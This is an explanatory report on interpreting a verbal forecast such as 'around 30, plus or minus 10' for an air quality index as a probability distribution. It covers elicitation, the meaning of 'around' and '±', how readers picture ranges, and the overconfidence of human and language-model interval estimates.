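# Choosing a probability distribution for a verbal forecast

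## What "around 30, plus or minus 10" leaves open

A probability distribution gives the probability of every value, or range of values, that an unknown number could take. A forecaster can use it to work out the chance that the number passes some threshold, and to grade the forecast once the number is known. Most people instead give a best guess, perhaps with a margin, and somebody then has to supply the distribution. Statisticians call this elicitation. Gosling (2018), in *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions*, defines it as translating a person's beliefs about uncertain quantities into a probability distribution, and warns that it is "far from being a precise science". In practice, it means questioning the person using a set procedure.

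*Common Probability Distributions*, a chapter of Jacob Steinhardt's lecture notes for a forecasting course at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of a forecast that a city's air quality index tomorrow will be "around 30, plus or minus 10". The index is the US Environmental Protection Agency's scale for reporting air pollution. AirNow's official guide, *Air Quality Index (AQI) Basics*, lists six categories, from "good" (0 to 50) to "hazardous" (301 and above). So 20, 30 and 40 all mean good air.

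The course text says that such a forecast implies a distribution with most of its probability between 20 and 40, but "most" could mean 55% or 99%. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, ranks nine ways of expressing uncertainty by precision. A full distribution ranks highest, followed by a summary with a stated probability, such as a 95% confidence interval. Bare ranges rank below that, and wording such as "around x" lower still. One of the review's examples of a bare range is India's 2014 tiger survey, which estimated the population at 1,945 to 2,491 with a mean estimate of 2,226. The quoted passage gives no probability that the true figure lies in that range. The air quality forecast combines a bare range with "around", so anyone turning it into a full distribution has to get the extra information from somewhere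 else.

Asking for a particular probability does not always help. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019), the statistician Anthony O'Hagan describes an exercise from one of his courses. Participants imagined driving a customer to Heathrow airport, a trip of 33 minutes in usual traffic, and gave an upper limit for the journey time. Some were asked for a limit they were 95% confident in, others for a "plausible" limit that they were almost sure the time would stay below. Both groups' first answers averaged about 90 minutes. O'Hagan calls this a single small sample, but it fits his view that people give a "very likely" range whatever percentage they are asked for.

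The phrase also leaves open how the probability is spread within the range. Suppose 80% of it falls between 20 and 40. A forecaster who thinks all those values are equally likely would put 40% between 25 and 35. One who has in mind a bell curve centred on 30 would put about 48% there. A third might expect an index near 23 if it is windy and near 37 if it isn't. This forecaster thinks 30 itself is rather unlikely, but could still say "around 30, plus or minus 10".

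The forecast leaves open how the remaining 20% is split outside the range. It could be 10% on each side, or 5% below and 15% above. How far the index could fall outside the range also matters. The index stops at zero, so a low surprise can miss the range by at most 20 points, while a high one can miss it by far more. On 19 August 2020, wildfire smoke drove the index at one East Oakland monitoring station from 57 at 4 a.m. to 181 at noon, as The Oaklandside (2020) reported. A figure for the whole day would smooth out some of that rise, and a forecaster who knew about the fires would hardly have said 30, but no low surprise could be that large. High values are also the ones people want a forecast for, since nobody changes their plans over the difference between 20 and 40.

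### Terms for describing a distribution

The cumulative probability of a value is the probability that the unknown number turns out at or below it. A percentile is the value that has a given cumulative probability. *Related Distributions*, a page in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's statistics handbook, writes the cumulative function as F(x) = Pr[X ≤ x] and treats the percentile function as its inverse. If the index has a 90% chance of being 40 or less, the cumulative probability of 40 is 0.9, and 40 is the 90th percentile.

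Percentiles can supply the missing probability. Unless a passage gives another reading, this report treats 20 as the 10th percentile of the air quality forecast and 40 as the 90th, which makes 20 to 40 an 80% range with a 10% chance on either side. This standard reading is a convention, adopted so that every later calculation starts from the same place. The words could equally mean that 10 is one standard deviation, or that 20 to 40 is a 95% range. The 80% range has a precedent in the same Berkeley course. In *Calibration Group Exercises* (2022), a class worksheet, students give every estimate as an 80% confidence interval, including student enrolment at Berkeley and the weight of the stones in the Great Pyramid.

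The area under a distribution's density curve between two values is the probability of landing between them. If a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve, has its 10th and 90th percentiles at 20 and 40, its density at 30 is about 0.051 per index point, so the index has roughly a 5% chance of landing within half a point of 30. At 40 the density is about 0.022.

A forecaster who says "around 30" could mean the median (the 50th percentile), the mean (the average of all the values weighted by their probabilities) or the mode (the value where the density peaks). These are equal in a normal distribution but differ in a lopsided one. When NIST drew 10,000 random numbers from a lognormal distribution, which takes only positive values and has a long right tail, the mean was 1.677, the median 0.989 and the mode 0.680.

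The standard deviation measures spread as the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. A normal distribution has about 68% of its probability within one standard deviation of the mean. The normal curve that matches the standard reading has a standard deviation of about 7.8, not 10. Because the calculation squares distances, a small chance of a remote value can account for most of the result. Suppose a forecaster keeps that normal curve for 98% of the probability and reserves the other 2% for a smoky day at 180. The 10th and 90th percentiles hardly move, to 20.1 and 40.9, and the median rises only to 30.2. But the mean rises to 33, and the standard deviation nearly triples, to about 22.4. The forecaster would say "around 30, plus or minus 10" in either case, which is a good reason to tie the words to percentiles rather than to a standard deviation.

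A distribution is skewed if one side stretches further than the other. The 2% reserve for smoke gives the forecast a right skew, even though 20 and 40 are equally far from 30. A tail is the probability far from the centre, and it is heavy if it shrinks slowly with distance.

The stated numbers constrain the tails least. Gosling imagines an expert who states a median and two quartiles (the 25th and 75th percentiles) that match a normal distribution exactly. A Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails, and a Cauchy distribution, which is symmetric with very heavy tails, can match them exactly too, as can infinitely many others. Even if the expert adds the 10th and 90th percentiles, practically any symmetric, single-peaked distribution still fits once Gosling allows for an imprecision of about 2.5 percentage points on each probability.

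The same thing happens with the air quality forecast. A Cauchy distribution with 20, 30 and 40 at its 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles gives a 5.1% chance of an index above 50, where the normal gives 0.5%. For an index above 100, the Cauchy gives about 1.5% and the normal practically zero. The three stated numbers don't rule out the Cauchy, but it is a poor choice for this quantity because it puts 3.4% of the probability below zero, where the index cannot go. It can also produce extreme values. NIST's sample of 10,000 Cauchy numbers ran from roughly −29,000 to 89,000, and its mean was 3.70 although the median was almost exactly zero.

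### Families and their parameters

People almost always choose a family of distributions instead of drawing a density curve freehand for each forecast. The members of a family differ only in the values of a few numbers, called parameters. The normal family has two. Changing the mean slides the bell curve along the scale, and changing the standard deviation widens or narrows it, but it stays bell-shaped. Some families also have a shape parameter. NIST's *Families of Distributions* illustrates this with the Weibull family, which engineers use to study reliability. As its shape parameter increases from 0.5 to 5, the curve changes from one that only falls to a right-skewed hump, and then to a fairly symmetric one.

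Two percentiles are usually enough to fix the parameters of a two-parameter family, and the standard reading supplies two, at 20 and 40. The 30 can then be used to check the fit. A normal distribution passes this check because 30 lies midway between 20 and 40. The choice of family determines the rest of the distribution, including the chance of an index above 50, on which the forecaster gave no opinion.

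Oakley and O'Hagan (2007) see two faults in this usual approach: it forces the expert's beliefs to fit the chosen family, and it doesn't account for the many other distributions that would match the stated numbers equally well. Their alternative uses no family and allows for imprecision in the expert's answers, which in principle fixes both faults. But a forecast of one short phrase gives so little information that the shape has to come largely from knowledge of the quantity itself, and choosing a family is a simple way to include that knowledge.

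### The course text's own answer

The Berkeley course text gives one explicit version of the forecast, a normal distribution with mean 30 and standard deviation 10. This puts about 68% of the probability between 20 and 40, so its 80% range is wider than the stated one, from 17.2 to 42.8. The chance of an index above 50 is 2.3%, more than four times what a normal distribution gives under the standard reading. Both versions use a normal distribution, so the difference comes entirely from what "plus or minus" means. In both, an index like East Oakland's 181 is at least fifteen standard deviations above the mean, which makes it practically impossible.

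The text presents this only as something a forecaster "might say" if pressed, and cautions against treating the normal as the default. According to the text, lognormal, power law and Poisson distributions are more common in practice because of the way many quantities arise. The lognormal and power law have much heavier tails than the normal, while the Poisson, which describes counts of rare events, has only somewhat thicker ones. The text compares the heights of American men, whose 99th percentile is 191.9 cm, about 9% above the median, with the share prices of S&P 500 companies, whose 99th percentile is nearly sixteen times the median. Even for heights, the normal fails at the extremes, since it predicts no women taller than 6 feet 8 inches and there are many.

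The course text supports its claim about which shapes are common with examples rather than a count, and none of the examples for its four families involve air quality. *Mixed Forecast of Air Quality Index with a Bibranch Parallel Architecture* describes the distribution of its index data as near-normal with a slight right skew, with a mean of 47.2, a median of 45 and a peak between 40 and 50. Fine particles, one of the pollutants behind the index, can be much more skewed. *Filling gaps in PM2.5 time series* covers 5,808 values from the city of Pavlodar between May 2024 and January 2025, with a mean of 34.29 micrograms per cubic metre, a median of 22.09 and a maximum above 250. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as these values would put about 16% of its probability below zero.

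Neither record determines the shape of tomorrow's forecast, because both show how pollution varied over many months, while a forecaster already knows today's reading and the weather and is uncertain only about what could change by tomorrow. But both records are skewed to the right, as with the smoke in Oakland, which is some reason to doubt a symmetric curve before fitting anything.

To turn the phrase into a usable distribution, an analyst first finds out what range the forecaster meant, and widens it if such ranges tend to be too narrow. The analyst then chooses a family that suits the quantity, fits its parameters to the stated numbers, and asks the forecaster whether they accept what the distribution implies. Once the true index is known, the analyst scores the forecast. If several people have made forecasts, the analyst combines their distributions into one.

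## Finding out what range the words state

The air quality forecast contains two hedges. A listener can learn from "around" which values the forecaster finds more likely, but very little about how far the range extends. "Plus or minus 10" gives the width.

### "Around" and "between"

The organiser of an evening lecture, asked how many people will come, could answer "between 20 and 40" or "around 30". In *On the Optimality of Vagueness*, Égré, Spector and colleagues (2020) argue that the vaguer answer, "around 30", carries extra information. Someone who says it seems to think 30 is the most likely number, and other numbers less likely the further they are from 30. "Between 20 and 40" suggests no such peak. Égré and colleagues admit that this intuition is subtle, and offer a model of where the peak could come from.

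In the model, "around 30" means within some distance of 30, and the listener doesn't know the distance, which is called the radius. A radius of 2 makes the range 28 to 32, and a radius of 25 makes it 5 to 55. The listener starts with a probability for every possible value and, independently, a probability for every possible radius. Hearing "around 30" rules out some combinations of the two, because a value k fits the statement only if the radius is at least as large as the distance from k to 30. So the listener multiplies the starting probability of each value by the chance that the radius reaches that far:

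P(k, given "around n") ∝ P(k) × P(radius ≥ |n − k|)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to": the listener still has to rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

The simplest case gives every value the same starting probability, and every radius too. The index can't go below zero, so the widest range centred on 30 is 0 to 60, and the radius can be any whole number from 0 to 30. That makes 31 radii. All of them reach the value 30, 21 of them reach 20, and only one reaches 0. These counts are the weights of the values, and over the whole range from 0 to 60 they add up to 961, which is 31². The chance of exactly 30 is therefore 31/961, or 3.2%. For 20 it is 2.2%, and for 0 it is 0.1%. For any number n, the formula is

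P(k) = (n − |n − k| + 1) / (n + 1)²

This distribution is a triangle with its peak at n. For "around 30", it puts about 56% of the probability between 20 and 40, and its 80% range is roughly 13 to 47. If the same listener heard "between 20 and 40", they would rule out every value outside that range and give each of the 21 values inside it a probability of 4.8%.

Most listeners don't start from equal probabilities, since anyone who lives in the city has some idea of its usual index. Égré and colleagues prove that "around" still shifts probability towards the named number, so that the nearer of two values always becomes more likely relative to the further one. In the example, 31 radii reach 30 and 11 reach 50. A listener who first thought 50 twice as likely as 30 would end up thinking it only 0.7 times as likely. One who first thought it four times as likely would still favour 50, by 1.4 to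 one, so the most likely value needn't be the number the forecaster named. "Between 20 and 60" would leave both listeners' odds between 30 and 50 unchanged.

The 56% depends heavily on the assumption about radii. If the listener thinks nobody would say "around 30" about a range wider than 15 to 45, the share between 20 and 40 rises to 88%. Égré and colleagues also describe a party guest who puts 80% of the probability on 60 to 80 people and reports "around 70". A listener who allows radii of up to 70 puts only 27% on that range. In this model, then, the listener learns where the speaker's distribution peaks but little about how wide it is.

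Égré and colleagues explain why a forecaster would choose "around" by assuming that a cooperative speaker picks the phrase that leaves the listener's probabilities closest to the speaker's own. They measure closeness by how much more the true value would surprise the listener than the speaker, on average. In their test case, the values run from 0 to 8, and the speaker rules out only 0 and 8 but puts 96% on 3 to 5. "Between 3 and 5" would exclude values the speaker thinks possible. "Between 1 and 7" includes all of those values, but leaves the listener with just 43% on 3 to 5. "Around 4" excludes nothing and raises that figure to 52%, and in the model it beats every "between" phrase.

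The economist Barton Lipman had earlier proved that vague language can never do better than precise language in a cooperative exchange. Égré and Spector (2024), in *Explaining vague language*, argue that the two results don't conflict, because Lipman counts language as vague when a speaker describes the same observation sometimes with one word and sometimes with another. Their own definition covers words such as "around", whose meaning leaves a quantity unspecified.

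In this model, the distribution for the air quality forecast has a peak only because the listener doesn't know the radius. If "plus or minus 10" fixes the radius at exactly 10, the distribution is flat from 20 to 40, as if the forecaster had said "between". To keep the peak, the listener has to treat the 10 as a rough margin. Most forecasters probably mean it that way, since few would call themselves wrong if the index came in at 41.

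### How wide people take "around" to be

Égré and colleagues assume a spread of radii. Ferson, O'Rawe and colleagues (2015) collected data that bear on this assumption in *Natural language of uncertainty*. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They took more than 800 sentences containing a number, most of them from a trivia website, removed any hedge, inserted one chosen at random, and swapped the number for another of similar size. A worker might see "Roughly 25% of Canadians are Protestant" next to "No more than 25% of Canadians are Protestant", and had to give the smallest and largest possible value for each. The experiment covered 16 cases, including "no hedge". Removing unanswered questions and gross errors, such as an extra zero, reduced the 6,752 ranges to 6,038.

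Workers interpreted "about", "around", "approximately" and "roughly" nearly identically, so an analyst can ignore which of the four a forecaster used. The kind of unit made no detectable difference either. Workers gave wider ranges for larger numbers and for rounder ones. The equation that Ferson and colleagues fitted for "around" predicts a range about 6 wide for "around 30", or 27 to 33, but only 2.6 wide for "around 33". Workers differed a lot, though. By the same equation, about one in six would give "around 30" a range at least as wide as 20 to 40.

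Many of the ranges were narrower than rounding alone implies. If someone rounds to the nearest ten and gets 30, the original figure could have been anything from 25 to 35, and a hedge should only widen that range. The ranges were too narrow in 48% of cases for "about", 44% for "approximately", 42% for "around" and 40% for "roughly". When the number had no hedge, 94% of the ranges had no width, meaning the workers took the number as exact.

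Ferson and colleagues connect this with the Red River flood of 1997. Forecasters predicted a crest of 49 feet, and residents believed their 52-foot dikes would hold. The river rose past 54 feet. The forecasters knew their figure was uncertain and assumed the public did too.

Égré and colleagues knew about the narrow ranges and suggest that people who have to name a range leave out values with a negligible probability. That can explain why nobody answers "0 to 60", but not a range as narrow as 27 to 33, which holds only 21% of the triangle's probability. In the model, 26 is almost as likely as 30, so people would have no reason to leave it out. It seems more likely that listeners expect small radii from the start, which the general formula allows and the flat version does not.

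The experiment can't show whether people take "around" to imply a peak, because the workers gave only a minimum and a maximum. In preliminary work, Ferson and colleagues found that people gave only a range even when asked for more detail, which is some evidence against a peak.

There are reasons not to use 27 to 33 for a weather forecast. The workers were reading trivia for small payments that reward speed, and some of the phrases were unnatural, such as "roughly 10,023". They were also interpreting other people's words. A forecaster who says "around 30" about tomorrow has far more uncertainty than someone rounding the height of a mountain. The experiment is better evidence that many people who hear "around 30" will take it as more precise than the forecaster meant.

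Interviewers also need to ask about some other words. For "nearly", some workers gave ranges on both sides of the number and others gave ranges only below it, and Ferson and colleagues advise interviewers to ask which sense the person means. For "above" and "over", 42% of the ranges started higher than the number itself, so people disagree about whether "above 40" includes 40.

"Could" and "can" are less informative because they may state only the top of the range. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) reviews experiments in which people saw that a batch of batteries had lasted from 1.5 to 3.5 hours and then completed sentences about them. They said that a battery *will* last 1.5 hours and *can* last 3.5, although as few as 5 to 10% lasted that long. If a forecaster uses "could" the same way, "the index could reach 40" puts 40 near the top of what they expect, perhaps at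 the 95th percentile, and leaves the middle of the distribution unstated.

### "Plus or minus"

Laboratories often have to interpret margins stated by others, and NIST's *Evaluating uncertainty components* gives rules for doing this when a scientist has no repeated measurements and relies on judgement, a handbook or a manufacturer's specification. Each rule converts a margin to a standard deviation, based on an assumption about how much the margin covers. For a confidence interval, NIST assumes a normal distribution unless the source indicates otherwise, and divides the margin by the factor for the confidence level, such as 1.96 for 95% or 2.576 for 99%. If the limits have a one-in-two chance of containing the value, the standard deviation is 1.48 times the margin. It is about equal to the margin if the chance is two in three, and a third of the margin if the limits contain almost all values.

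When the limits are hard, meaning the value is practically certain to lie between them, the standard deviation is the margin divided by √3 for a flat distribution and by √6 for a triangular one. NIST calls the flat distribution a reasonable default when nothing else is known, and suggests a normal or triangular one if values near the centre are more likely.

The table applies these rules to a margin of 10 around 30. The 80% and 90% rows use the same method with factors of 1.28 and 1.645. The last two columns follow from each distribution.

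| What the margin of 10 holds | Standard deviation | 80% range | Chance above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, normal | 14.8 | 11 to 49 | 8.9% |
| Two thirds, normal | 10 | 17.2 to 42.8 | 2.3% |
| 80%, normal (standard reading) | 7.8 | 20 to 40 | 0.5% |
| 90%, normal | 6.1 | 22.2 to 37.8 | 0.05% |
| 95%, normal | 5.1 | 23.5 to 36.5 | 0.004% |
| Almost all (99.73%), normal | 3.3 | 25.7 to 34.3 | practically zero |
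| Everything, flat | 5.8 | 22 to 38 | zero |
| Everything, triangular | 4.1 | 24.5 to 35.5 | zero |

So the same three words can mean standard deviations that differ by a factor of more than four. Depending on the reading, the chance of an index above 50, where the official category changes from good to moderate, ranges from one in eleven to zero.

All of these readings are plausible. The examples in *Evaluation of measurement data* (Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, 2008), the international guide to measurement uncertainty, use the ± sign in at least four ways. A machinist reports a length as 10.11 ± 0.04 mm, meaning that the true length has a 50% chance of lying in that range. A certificate for an electrical resistor uses the sign to give a 99% range. In the guide's model sentences for reporting the mass of a 100-gram standard, the number after the sign is one standard deviation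 in one sentence and half the width of a 95% range in another.

JCGM advises scientists to avoid ± "whenever possible" when the margin is a single standard deviation, because the sign has traditionally marked a range with a high level of confidence and readers may think the margin is such a range. When it is, JCGM recommends the form y ± U, as long as the report also gives the approximate level of confidence and the multiple of the standard deviation that U represents. That multiple is generally between 2 and 3.

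A listener trained in measurement might well assume that ±10 covers at least 95% of the probability, which would make the standard deviation 5 or less. Statisticians and many scientists are used to reading ±10 as one standard deviation, as in the Berkeley course text. A person making a casual forecast has probably not thought of either meaning.

JCGM's guide also gives a reason for using peaked shapes. A flat distribution drops from its full height to zero at each limit, and JCGM considers such steps often unphysical, since values near the limits are usually less likely than values near the middle. For the air quality forecast, a flat distribution would make 40 as likely as 30 and 41 impossible, which hardly anyone would believe about the weather.

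### The shape readers see behind a range

Readers also have to fill in the shape of the distribution, and different readers assume different shapes. *At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) reports three studies of how people picture the distribution behind a range. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, people saw a range with no information about its distribution and chose whether all values were equally likely, central values were more likely, or extreme values were more likely. Roughly equal shares chose the first two options, and a small percentage chose the third.

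People were more likely to see a roughly normal shape if they were more numerate or if they got a best estimate along with the range. Simple graphs made readers' answers more alike. Because "around 30, plus or minus 10" includes a best estimate, there is some reason to expect it to suggest a peak to more people than "20 to 40" would.

People occasionally take one end of a range as the correct value. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* summarises an early experiment by Johnson and Slovic in which a message gave the most likely cancer risk from a chemical in drinking water as 1 in a million, and the possible range as zero to 10 in a million. About half of the respondents thought the highest figure was correct.

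Rinne and Mazzocco (2013), in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, tested how people interpret ranges that come with a stated probability. They gave 200 psychology students forecasts of annual rainfall in invented towns and analysed the answers of 194. One forecast was that Grand Prairie averages 30 inches, with a 95% chance that any given year will be within 12 inches of that. Other versions gave a 90% range of ±10 inches, a 75% range of ±7 and a 60% range of ±5. All four ranges fit the same normal distribution, with a standard deviation of about 6 inches. The students judged how likely the rainfall was to be within 3, 6 and 9 inches of the average. The correct answers were 38%, 68% and 86%.

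From each student's three answers, Rinne and Mazzocco worked out whether a normal distribution, a flat one or a more sharply peaked one (a t distribution) fitted best. The result depended on the percentage in the forecast:

| Range in the forecast | Normal fits best | Sharply peaked fits best | Flat fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (±5 inches) | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| 75% (±7 inches) | 40% | 35% | 25% |
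| 90% (±10 inches) | 28% | 28% | 44% |
| 95% (±12 inches) | 20% | 32% | 48% |

With the 95% range, students put the chance of landing within 6 inches at about 58%, ten points too low. Students did best with the moderate ranges, and Rinne and Mazzocco, who did not test 80%, suggest 75% as a better convention than 95% for the general public. Three answers are very few to fit a curve to, and Rinne and Mazzocco warn that many individual classifications may be arbitrary, so the trend down the table is more trustworthy than any single figure in it.

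Students with higher maths scores made smaller errors overall, but when they saw a 90% or 95% range, more than half of the 67 highest scorers gave answers that best fitted a flat distribution. Rinne and Mazzocco suspect that these students reasoned proportionally, assigning half the probability to half the width. Dieckmann and colleagues found that numerate people lean towards a normal shape, but Rinne and Mazzocco found this only for the narrower ranges.

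These experiments are about readers, and a forecaster may have a clearer picture than a reader does, but an analyst is also a reader. If two analysts see only "20 to 40", one could easily draw a flat distribution and the other a bell curve, and each would think theirs was the obvious choice.

### Questions for the forecaster

A short conversation clears up most of this. It should start with the quantity being forecast, because two people can't usefully discuss the width of a range if they have different quantities in mind. They may need to settle whether the forecast is for the day's official index or the worst hour, and whether it covers one monitoring station or the whole city. JCGM's rules for reporting a measurement also begin by requiring a full description of the quantity.

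Teigen distinguishes ranges that reflect variation in the world from ranges that reflect a speaker's limited knowledge, and "plus or minus 10" could be either. A forecaster might mean that the index will swing between 20 and 40 during the day. The daily figure could then be much more certain than the margin suggests, so the analyst needs to ask for a separate margin for it.

The most important question is how much probability the range holds. Instead of requesting an 80% range, it works better to keep the forecaster's range and ask for its probability: "On ten days when you'd make this forecast, how many times would the index come out between 20 and 40?" O'Hagan's Heathrow exercise suggested that the percentage requested makes little difference to the range, and Teigen reports that software developers gave equally wide ranges for the time their tasks would take at 90%, 75% and 50% confidence.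 Rinne and Mazzocco describe an experiment by Teigen and Jørgensen in which people gave ranges at a set confidence, such as 90%, and later judged that the ranges would contain the true value far less often, for example half the time. People acknowledge more uncertainty in the second answer, but it may still need correcting, since their ranges miss the true value more often than they expect.

With a normal distribution, an answer of nine days in ten gives a standard deviation of 6.1, eight gives 7.8, seven gives 9.6 and six gives 11.9. For six days in ten, the 80% range is about 15 to 45.

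Asking whether 41 would astonish the forecaster will show whether they regard 20 and 40 as hard limits. A yes points to one of the two distributions with hard limits, though it would be a strange answer for tomorrow's air. It also helps to ask whether the index is equally likely to be above or below 30, and whether a result over 40 is as likely as one under 20. If the forecaster hesitates over the last question because of a fire upwind, the forecast is skewed even though its wording is symmetric.

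One more comparison shows the shape of the distribution inside the range. The forecaster chooses whether to bet on 25 to 35 or on the two outer stretches, 20 to 25 and 35 to 40, which together are just as wide. A forecaster with a flat distribution in mind should have no preference. Under the standard reading with a normal curve, the middle is the better bet by about three to two. A forecaster who prefers the outer stretches has the windy-or-still kind of forecast in mind, which no single-peaked curve will represent well.

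If there is time for only one of these questions, it should be the one about the ten days. A wrong answer about the shape of the distribution between 20 and 40 shifts only a few percentage points of probability within that range, while a wrong guess at how much probability the range holds can change the standard deviation severalfold.

### When the forecaster can't be reached

Often the forecast is a line in an email or a news report and there's nobody to ask, but the source may still follow a convention. Scientific papers and calibration certificates usually explain what their margins mean. If the forecaster has made similar statements before, you can use that record to answer the question about the ten days.

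Failing that, the standard reading is a sensible default. No experiment has shown that this is what people mean by "plus or minus 10", but it lies between the two technical conventions, one standard deviation and 95%, so it can't be very far from either. If the forecaster meant one standard deviation, the default makes the distribution 22% too narrow. If they meant 95%, it makes the distribution about one and a half times as wide as it should be. Unlike the flat and triangular readings, the default also leaves some probability outside the range.

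A bare "around 30" has no comparable default. The triangular formula gives an 80% range of 13 to 47, and the Mechanical Turk workers' typical answer was 27 to 33, but neither is specific to air quality. The formula's width is proportional to the number, so "around 300" would get a range ten times as wide. The width has to come from knowledge of the quantity, such as how much the city's index usually changes from one day to the next. "Around 30" provides only the centre and perhaps the peak.

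The analyst should write the chosen reading beside the distribution ("margin read as an 80% range, forecaster not consulted") and then try the other readings. The chance of an index above 40 is 16% if the margin is one standard deviation, 10% if it is the default 80% range and 2.5% if it is a 95% range. Someone deciding whether to go for a run would make the same choice in all three cases. If the decision does change, it is worth trying harder to reach the forecaster.

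## Correcting ranges that are too narrow

Suppose the forecaster gives 20 to 40 as an 80% range for the index. Only past results can show what percentage of the forecaster's 80% ranges contain the true value. Psychologists call this percentage the hit rate. People's hit rates are usually well below the percentage they state, so a distribution fitted to their ranges will usually be too narrow.

### How often people's ranges contain the truth

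McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals for 90% ranges on 40 quantities. Half of the questions were about the university and half about the IT industry, so each group was expert in one half and novice in the other. The instructions told everyone to expect about four misses in 40. On questions with a percentage as the answer, such as the share of students who were postgraduates, the experts' ranges contained the truth 44% of the time and the novices' 41%. On questions about other quantities, such as the number of undergraduates, the experts' ranges contained it 43% of the time and the novices' 36%.

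The midpoints of the experts' ranges were closer to the truth, which raises the hit rate. On the percentage questions their ranges were also narrower, which lowers it, and the two effects nearly cancelled. So if an expert says "30, plus or minus 10", the 30 deserves more trust than a novice's would, but the margin may not. Listeners don't expect the effects to cancel. McKenzie and colleagues asked another 136 students to predict the results for the percentage questions, and the students guessed that experts' ranges would contain the truth 75% of the time and novices' ranges 48%.

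Most earlier studies of professionals found similar hit rates. McKenzie and colleagues cite work by Russo and Schoemaker in which people in advertising, petroleum and money management gave 90% and 95% ranges that typically hit 40 to 60% of the time. In a study by Önkal and colleagues, experts and novices forecast exchange rates a day and a week ahead, and their 90% ranges had hit rates between 40% and 56%. The exception was a group of auditors, whose 50% and 80% ranges tended to be too wide and whose 98% ranges hit 93% of the time. But the experimenters had trained the auditors in detail and let them revise their answers, so professional knowledge may not explain their results.

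The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters contains decades of economists' forecasts. Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024) summarises a study of these forecasts. On average, the economists were 53% confident in their forecasts, but they were right 23% of the time. Their errors showed little sign of optimism, so the problem was mostly that their ranges were too narrow.

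How far ahead the economists were forecasting also matters. On the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's blog, Liberty Street Economics, the bank's researchers reported that stated uncertainty in the same survey matched the size of the errors for shorter-run forecasts but not for those more than a year ahead. Slashdot's *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* reports that errors on the longer forecasts were two to four times the stated uncertainty, and that economists usually overestimated their errors on forecasts less than three months out.

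Soll and Klayman (2004), in a paper also called *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, looked for the cause of the shortfall. Some of it can arise without any bias, because people set their widths inconsistently. If a forecaster's 80% ranges are half as wide as they should be on one day and one and a half times as wide on the next, the average width is correct, but with a normal distribution the hit rates are 48% and 95%, which average only 71%. Soll and Klayman concluded that this inconsistency was a minor part of the problem, and that the main cause was that ranges were systematically too narrow for what people knew, sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be.

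### Is it the question or the forecaster?

In everyday life, people expect a range to be informative as well as right. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of a house that one person values at $480,000 to $520,000 and another at $200,000 to $800,000. If it sells for $525,000, many people would call the narrow estimate the better one, even though the price fell outside it.

This is the basis of an objection to calling narrow ranges overconfident. Someone asked for a 90% range may give a guess that would suit a conversation and pay little attention to the unfamiliar "90%". That would explain why people give ranges of similar width whatever percentage they are asked for, and why they later expect fewer of their ranges to contain the answer than that percentage implies. It also fits Soll and Klayman's finding that people were much less overconfident when they chose between two possible answers.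 Asking about each end of the range separately should help too. For the question "What value are you 90% sure the index will stay below?", 60 is as definite an answer as 40, so people have no incentive to choose the lower number.

The wording of the question explains only part of the overconfidence. When Soll and Klayman asked for a single 80% range, it contained the truth 39% of the time. When they asked separately for a lower and an upper bound, each with 90% confidence, the hit rate rose to 57%, which closes less than half of the gap to 80%. The economists in the Philadelphia survey spread their probability over a fixed set of intervals instead of choosing a range, so they gain nothing by sounding precise, but they were still much too confident.

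An analyst doesn't need to settle the question of rationality, because the range needs widening either way. The objection gives more reason to doubt "around 30, plus or minus 10", since that is the kind of conversational guess it describes. It is also a reason to try a better question before applying any correction factor.

### Ranges from language models

People also ask large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, for numerical forecasts, and the newest evidence on their ranges is mixed. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave six models the plans that researchers had registered before running economic experiments and asked for the size of the effects. The models had no web access, and she used only results that came out after their training data ended. This left 1,459 questions from 36 papers for the older models and 862 from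 21 papers for the newest, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile, which should contain the result 80% of the time, did so between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time for five of the six models and 65.3% of the time for the oldest, GPT-5.1. The models also gave wider ranges for the effects that proved harder to predict. With so few papers, a shortfall of a few percentage points would be hard to detect, but these ranges clearly don't need doubling.

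In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models for 90% ranges on news questions, such as the size of the silver shortage in 2025. None of the models gave ranges that contained the true answer at least 90% of the time. The best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, managed 79.1% over 1,000 questions, and the worst 61.5%. The models did worst on very large numbers. Most gave ranges that contained the answer more than 80% of the time when it was between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of the time when it was above 100,000. McKenzie and colleagues suspected that large numbers were also harder for their students, who did worst on IT questions where the true values averaged 27 billion.

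Models, like people, change their ranges only a little when asked for a different confidence level. In Qin and Andriushchenko's tests, asking for a 90% range instead of leaving the level open raised GPT-5.4's hit rate from 68% to 75%. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested small models of that time on questions that call for an order of magnitude, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. GPT-4o mini's 90% ranges contained the answer 63% of the time and its 99% ranges 64%. Across the models, 99% ranges contained it about 65% of the time on average.

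Telling a model to think for longer does not reliably correct ranges that are too narrow. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked models for 95% ranges on 400 population statistics, such as the share of Americans who had smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, and more reasoning effort made no consistent difference.

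These studies differ in subject, percentage, prompt and generation of model, so we can't tell from them which difference made Vivalt's ranges so much better. She did ask for percentiles and told the models to allow for sampling error in the experiments as well as their own uncertainty, which is sensible with a human forecaster too. Her result is a reason to check a model on the kind of question at hand before widening its ranges.

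### Asking again

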